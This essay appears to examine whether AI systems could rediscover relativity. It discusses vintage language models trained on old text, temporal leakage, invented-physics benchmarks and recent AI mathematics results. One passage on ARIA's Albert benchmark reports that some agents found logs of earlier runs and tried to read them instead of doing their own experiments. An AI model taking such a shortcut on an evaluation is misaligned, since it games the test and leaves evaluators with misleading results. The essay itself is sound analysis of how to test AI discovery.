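Einstein could not have deduced the equivalence principle, because it was one of the premises of general relativity. He reached it by imagining someone falling from a roof and realising that the person would feel no gravity. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", reasoning by acting on a mental model of the world, and thinks it depends on bodily experience that language models don't have. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models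 might* reports that he accepts language models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms. His claim is about inferring causes that nobody has yet put into words.

Zahavy's point about scarce data is persuasive for general relativity, but less so for special relativity, where the Michelson–Morley result clearly conflicted with expectations. It is also less relevant to Hassabis's 1911 version than it seems, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in 1907. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have caught the error that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913. A system with a 1911 cutoff would still need several ideas, including that falling objects follow the straightest paths through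 curved spacetime. But a test of the jump that Zahavy considers impossible would need a cutoff before 1907.

### Does the jump need a body?

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite Max Planck as a counterexample to the idea that abduction always needs a body. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is a new constant. He reached this through mathematics, without imagining any physical sensation.

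Balani and Panda still doubt that language models can make the jump, for a different reason. They argue that Planck abandoned classical physics because it predicted infinite energy, an error too serious to accept, whereas a language model uses no more energy to give a wrong answer than a right one. This argument is less convincing. Historians generally think Planck was trying to justify a formula that fitted new measurements, and that physicists came to see the infinity as a crisis only later. Errors also use up computing time for an AI agent that keeps revising a theory until it fits the data.

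In a reply to Zahavy, Yong Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later found another route to Einstein's equations. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory, assumed that a massless particle called the graviton carries gravity, and reached the equations mostly by deduction. A system with a 1911 cutoff couldn't take this route, because the quantum theory it requires didn't exist yet. But Feynman's work shows that a theory can have more than one starting point, so a machine need not use Einstein's.

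Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes an AI model that was shown a diagram from research on gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics behind the diagram was equivalent to a method cosmologists use to map mass, and then verified this. Farmer calls such a step "identity abduction", the recognition that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle arguably has this form too. A single case can disprove the claim that models never take such a step, as Farmer says, but it can't show how often they do or how much help they need.

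Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of the jump by asking 14 models to complete unfinished mathematical structures. In the smallest example, the natural answer is a missing set with one element. The researchers added rules that made this answer impossible and left only one solution, a set of three elements in which one stays fixed and the other two swap places. On one family of problems, three models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the correct but unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them.

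So models can abandon a default when someone tells them which conditions it violates. But Shi and colleagues supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that Einstein had to find his own. Together, the replies make "structurally incapable" look too strong, though none of them shows a model proposing a new principle of physics.

### Choosing the question

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI falls short in choosing what to work on. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions and predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. As of July 2026, they found AI examples of the first two but none of the third, which includes general relativity. They don't think AI lacks creativity, and mention AlphaGo's move 37 and an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős.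 In their view, novel ideas are easy to produce, but it is hard to judge which ones will prove worth years of effort. Physicists rarely write down how they make this judgment, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field.

The wording of the relativity test therefore matters. It took some insight to look for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, so telling the system to find one would remove much of what Shalyt and colleagues want to measure. Even with that instruction, there is more than one reasonable answer. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a consistent theory of this kind, which was simpler than Einstein's and predicted that gravity would not bend light. A system that arrived at Nordström's theory would fail the test even though it had done excellent physics.

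### Almost no human would pass

More than a thousand physicists were working in 1905, and only one of them published special relativity. If nearly every human would fail a test for human-level generality, failing it can't show that a system lacks human-level generality in the ordinary sense.

Hassabis can reply that his standard covers everything human brains have done, including Einstein's work. By that standard, a system that fails might still match most physicists. A system also has advantages that Einstein lacked. Benrimoh and colleagues note that it could draw on all the knowledge of the period, which no human could read, and developers could run thousands of copies. On the other hand, far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train modern models, so a failure might come from too little training data, as Benrimoh and colleagues also recognise.

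One failed run would be weak evidence against a system. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of success, roughly the share of physicists who managed it in 1905, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. They would then have thousands of wrong theories and perhaps a few right ones. If they used their knowledge of relativity to pick out a right one, they would be doing the selection themselves, which Shalyt and colleagues consider the hardest part. The system should therefore have to choose its best theory before anyone grades the results.

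### Hints from hindsight

The testers' knowledge of the answer affects the whole experiment. They choose relativity because they know there was something to find, and they choose the cutoff date because they know when the necessary ideas and evidence were available. Any further selection of data or problems can also hint at the answer. For example, Michael Hla, an independent researcher, gave a model trained on pre-1900 text Einstein's elevator thought experiment, according to 张. That thought experiment contains much of the equivalence principle.

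The ban on hints deals with part of this. Testers could also mix the real question with others from the period that led nowhere, such as where to look for Vulcan or what the ether is made of, and let the system decide which to pursue. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, objects that nobody can check claims of AI discovery when the training data aren't searchable and reports leave out what people said to the model. Testers could address both problems by publishing the archive of old texts and every prompt.

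Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, would exclude human writing because it might leak the answer. In one of Yin's seven tests, a system receives only the positions of objects in the night sky and has to work out that the planets orbit the Sun. This prevents most leaks, but it works only for discoveries that a large, self-contained dataset can support. If Zahavy is right about how little data Einstein had, general relativity isn't one of them.

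Another option is to test a system on invented physics. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built a simple AI scientist called Albert to explore simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours, so facts memorised from textbooks are of little help. Shalyt and colleagues also recommend artificial worlds. The designers still know the laws, but a program could generate thousands of worlds at random, so nobody would have to pick a problem with a known solution in mind. The program would draw its laws from a range that people had defined.

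Only an unsolved problem removes hindsight completely. Benrimoh and colleagues propose a second stage in which systems that had reproduced past breakthroughs would receive all current knowledge and work on open questions. Nobody could leak the answers, but checking what a system proposed would take time. Astronomers, for example, took four years to confirm general relativity's prediction about the bending of starlight.

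## Attempts to run the relativity test

In 2026 several small teams trained models only on old text and tried to get them to reproduce a later discovery. Philip Ball surveyed these attempts for *Nature* in September, and according to 张's summary they had mostly failed. No successful attempt seems to have appeared since. But all these models were tiny by 2026 standards, so their failures are poor evidence about what AI in general can discover.

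### Machina Mirabilis

The most direct attempt was Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026). Hla wanted a model with a 1900 cutoff to arrive at special relativity, general relativity and quantum mechanics.

Hla first trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next token, or word fragment, in about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on old physics books, and after that on examples of instructions and answers, so that it would reply to a question instead of continuing it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers, a modern model graded them, and training made answers like the high-graded ones more likely.

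In the prompts, Hla described results that physicists of the time could have observed, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also supplied thought experiments, including Einstein's elevator, and asked which assumption had to be wrong. This is far more help than the formal protocol would allow.

Even so, the model mostly failed. In its best-known answer, about the photoelectric effect, it suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses. This is close to the light quantum that Einstein proposed in 1905, but that idea belongs to quantum theory, not relativity, and the model didn't develop it. More often, 张 reports, it imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

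A model that produces many plausible sentences about light will sometimes produce one that sounds like Einstein, and a reader who knows the answer will notice it. To show that it had the idea, the model would have to use it, for example to predict how the energy of electrons ejected from a metal changes with the colour of the light.

Hla's model was also weak at general language tasks. It scored 0.14 on a test of general language ability, against 0.26 for a model trained the same way on modern web text. It could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words for the question and answer together. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity is several times longer.

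Later knowledge could also have reached the model in two ways. The first is through the training text. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a model card published under the username mhla, Hla acknowledges that the standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data". Hla therefore trained another version from a base restricted to pre-1900 text, with five passes through the filtered physics books. The second is through the modern judge, which was built with knowledge of relativity. If it gives better grades to answers that lean towards relativity, the model could learn part of the solution in training even if the corpus contained no post-1900 text.

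Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, a sister model with a later cutoff, trained on about 40 billion tokens. It is better suited to a test of special relativity because its training data cover Lorentz's electron theory. But Hla built its corpus from books and newspapers, while physicists published most of the relevant work in journals.

### Talkie and the problem of dates

A larger model followed in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers chose that cutoff because American works from before then are out of copyright. The cutoff is too late for the relativity test, since both of Einstein's theories were in textbooks by 1930. Talkie is still useful for what its developers learned about building such models.

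Levine and colleagues found that temporal leakage is hard to stop, because a library catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. They trained a classifier to detect anachronistic phrases and used it to filter the corpus, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The full model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

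Even a very low rate of dating errors lets in a lot of text from after the cutoff. If one document in 100,000 is wrongly dated to before the cutoff, and those documents are of average length, 260 billion tokens will include 2.6 million from after it, or roughly two dozen books. This hardly matters for most purposes, but in a relativity test one of those books could be a popular introduction to Einstein, which would explain the theory the model is supposed to derive.

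Testers can search for obvious words such as "Einstein" and "spacetime", but they also need a check on the finished model. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. If a model gives a text of *n* bytes the probability *p*, its surprise is:

surprise = −log₂(*p*) / *n*

Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The same measure could show whether relativity had leaked into a model's training data. Testers would measure the model's surprise at the statement that the Sun deflects starlight by 1.7 arcseconds, then repeat the test with other numbers in place of 1.7. If the model has a 1911 cutoff, its surprise should be no lower for 1.7 than for the other numbers.

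Researchers also have to transcribe old text from paper, usually with optical character recognition (OCR), which introduces many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary OCR text reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Physics texts probably end up with more errors than most, because equations are harder to scan than prose. Modern AI systems transcribe old pages more accurately, but the team found that they sometimes insert modern facts, which is another source of leakage.

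Training a vintage model to hold a conversation causes a similar problem. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts and took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they still used Claude models as the judge and as a conversation partner, and the smaller talkie spoke in modern-style lists after this training. The team hopes future vintage models will be good enough to do the judging.

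To measure how much the old text limited talkie, the team trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, but about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Every attempt at the relativity test should have a twin like this. If the twin can't work through the light clock correctly even after training on texts about relativity, a model of that size is too weak for the test, and the vintage model's failure isn't evidence about its ability to invent. The vintage model's failure to find the theory is much more informative if the twin can use it.

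Levine and colleagues also gave vintage models a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new programs. The models wrote some correct ones, but only single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. So it had some grasp of inverse operations, but this step is far smaller than the one Hassabis asks for.

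### An easier discovery

Within days of talkie's release, the writer Robin Sloan tried it on a less demanding discovery, which became the basis of digital computing. In his master's thesis of the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits can carry out the logic George Boole devised in the 19th century. Two switches in series act as "and", since current flows only if both are closed, and two in parallel act as "or", since it flows if either is closed.

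In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026), Sloan describes asking talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to Boole's logic. The question nearly contains the discovery, but talkie replied "I think not" and added that logic cannot be illustrated with electricity.

Sloan doesn't consider this a fair test, because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length or to reconsider its first answer. Asking a single question also gives little evidence of how often it would succeed in a thousand attempts. But the target is a good choice. Sloan suspects that general relativity is too hard, and that science would also gain from machines that notice when one thing is really another. Someone in that period could certainly have made the connection, since Charles Sanders Peirce described it in a letter in 1886. A series of targets like this, from easy to hard, would let testers see vintage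 models improve long before any could attempt relativity.

### Too little old text

The relativity test is hard to run on a strong model because the strongest models were trained on many thousands of accounts of relativity, and a model trained without them is limited to what people wrote before 1905 or 1911.

There isn't enough old text to train a leading model. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter to make good use of its computing budget. Talkie had exactly 20, and Hla's model had fewer than 7. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Developers now train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. An earlier cutoff would shrink the supply further. Adding German and French text would help, and Levine and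 colleagues call other languages a high priority. They hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

More efficient training may eventually let models learn to reason from much less text, as people do from far less than a trillion words. Until then, a failed run shows only that a model of roughly 2020 quality can't rediscover relativity, which most people would have expected.

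One way to use a modern model anyway is to disguise the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that a model can't simply recall the answer by its name. But a good physicist would recognise the light clock under any description, and a strong model may too. The disguise would have to prevent the model from recognising the problem without changing the problem itself.

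### Worlds with invented laws

Invented physics also gets round the shortage of old text. Researchers can test the strongest models available, provided that they keep the laws secret.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) gives results from June for Albert, the agency's AI scientist. Albert worked in five worlds, based on physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules. It had three to six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours. It made initial observations, then repeatedly proposed several hypotheses and ran an experiment to test one, until it was ready to submit a theory.

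Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and two when it used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology or genetics worlds, which included some rules that no model found. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, and both companies have since released stronger models.

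The scoring is generous in some ways. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. If a model has a 30% chance of finding all five rules in one run, it has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), a longer account of the project, also points out that the scoring doesn't penalize a model for adding false rules to the correct ones. However, a rule that is only partly right earns no credit.

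Leakage also occurred here. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

Albert's results are evidence that language models can find laws they have never read about. Einstein's problem was different because physicists in 1905 already had a theory of space and time that almost nobody thought needed replacing, whereas Albert starts with instruments for finding rules and the information that there are rules to find. A harder version of the benchmark could begin with a theory that fits nearly all the observations but has one wrong fundamental assumption.

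*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that predicts well has also found the law behind its predictions. The researchers trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in systems it had never seen. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance to the star. A model that had discovered the law should have needed few examples, but this one failed, producing a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. The researchers concluded that it had learned a collection of shortcuts.

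In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced much of this failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the model did not represent neighbouring bins as close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to the training data, which made the model more robust to its own small errors.

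With these two changes, the model learned to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done in the 17th century. To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the stretch of past positions that the model could see. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

A planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, so its last two positions are enough to predict the next one. A model given only the recent past can't fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, and the model in this test developed an internal representation of the gravitational force.

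So the original result does not show that this type of model cannot find physical laws. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. Their assumption that the future depends only on the present state is general, as they say, but it is also a substantial piece of physics, and they chose the setting that produced Newton's law. Both studies used small models trained only on orbits. A modern coding agent could write a program to fit formulas to the same data, so the studies provide little evidence about what such an agent would find.

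### What the discoveries of 2026 show

The other way to avoid the dilemma is to look at what AI has discovered instead of what it can rediscover. There is far more evidence on this than a year ago, most of it from mathematics.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the function

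ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from a known set of trivial cases, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. This sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it passed two independent verifiers.

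Memory can't explain this, because there was no proof to remember. Still, Alpöge and Claude had a question that mathematicians had been refining for more than 150 years, and they could use a machine to check each step.

Mullainathan thinks some of this work goes beyond search. According to 张, he called the disproof in May of Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture a real conceptual advance because the AI system had introduced small new abstractions. But he thought the system, unlike Einstein, was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature.

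AI has also become very good at physics calculations. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions, each about a day's work for a leading expert. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When Raju's team gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it correctly identified errors in the human solutions instead, and its final score was 49 out of 50. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," Raju said.

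Physics, unlike mathematics, also needs experiments to determine whether a theory is right. Marcela Carena, who heads Canada's Perimeter Institute, told The New York Times (2026) that a theory can be consistent and still describe a universe other than ours. The experiments needed to test a theory of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, are far beyond current technology. 任平生 (2026), in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, found no major AI-led discovery in physics as of early December.

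OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces, shows how far the recent successes are from relativity. Its 1,147-page proof deals with one half of a famous problem, whether the theory exists as rigorous mathematics. Steed (2026), in *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, explains that physicists had long taken for granted that it does, so the proof made an accepted theory more secure. Special relativity, by contrast, undermined the accepted idea of the ether.

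### Who posed the problem?

People had posed all of these problems before AI solved them. Researchers quoted in Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* agree with Shalyt and colleagues that machines still lack the taste to choose questions worth asking.

Computers have been posing new problems, in the literal sense, for decades. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that produced conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. But people had chosen the quantities that Graffiti compared, and they decided which of its conjectures deserved attention.

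Today's systems also make choices within a problem. Albert selects which hypothesis to test next, and GPT-6 Astra rejected the premise of a question, answering that the human answers were wrong. Physicists in 1905 also needed to persist in rejecting accepted answers. But someone else had already chosen the problem that each AI system worked on.

Researchers could test the larger choice directly by asking a system which open questions in physics deserve ten years of work, which accepted assumption it would give up first, and why. They would seal its answers alongside those of leading physicists and, a decade later, compare both sets with what the field had learned.
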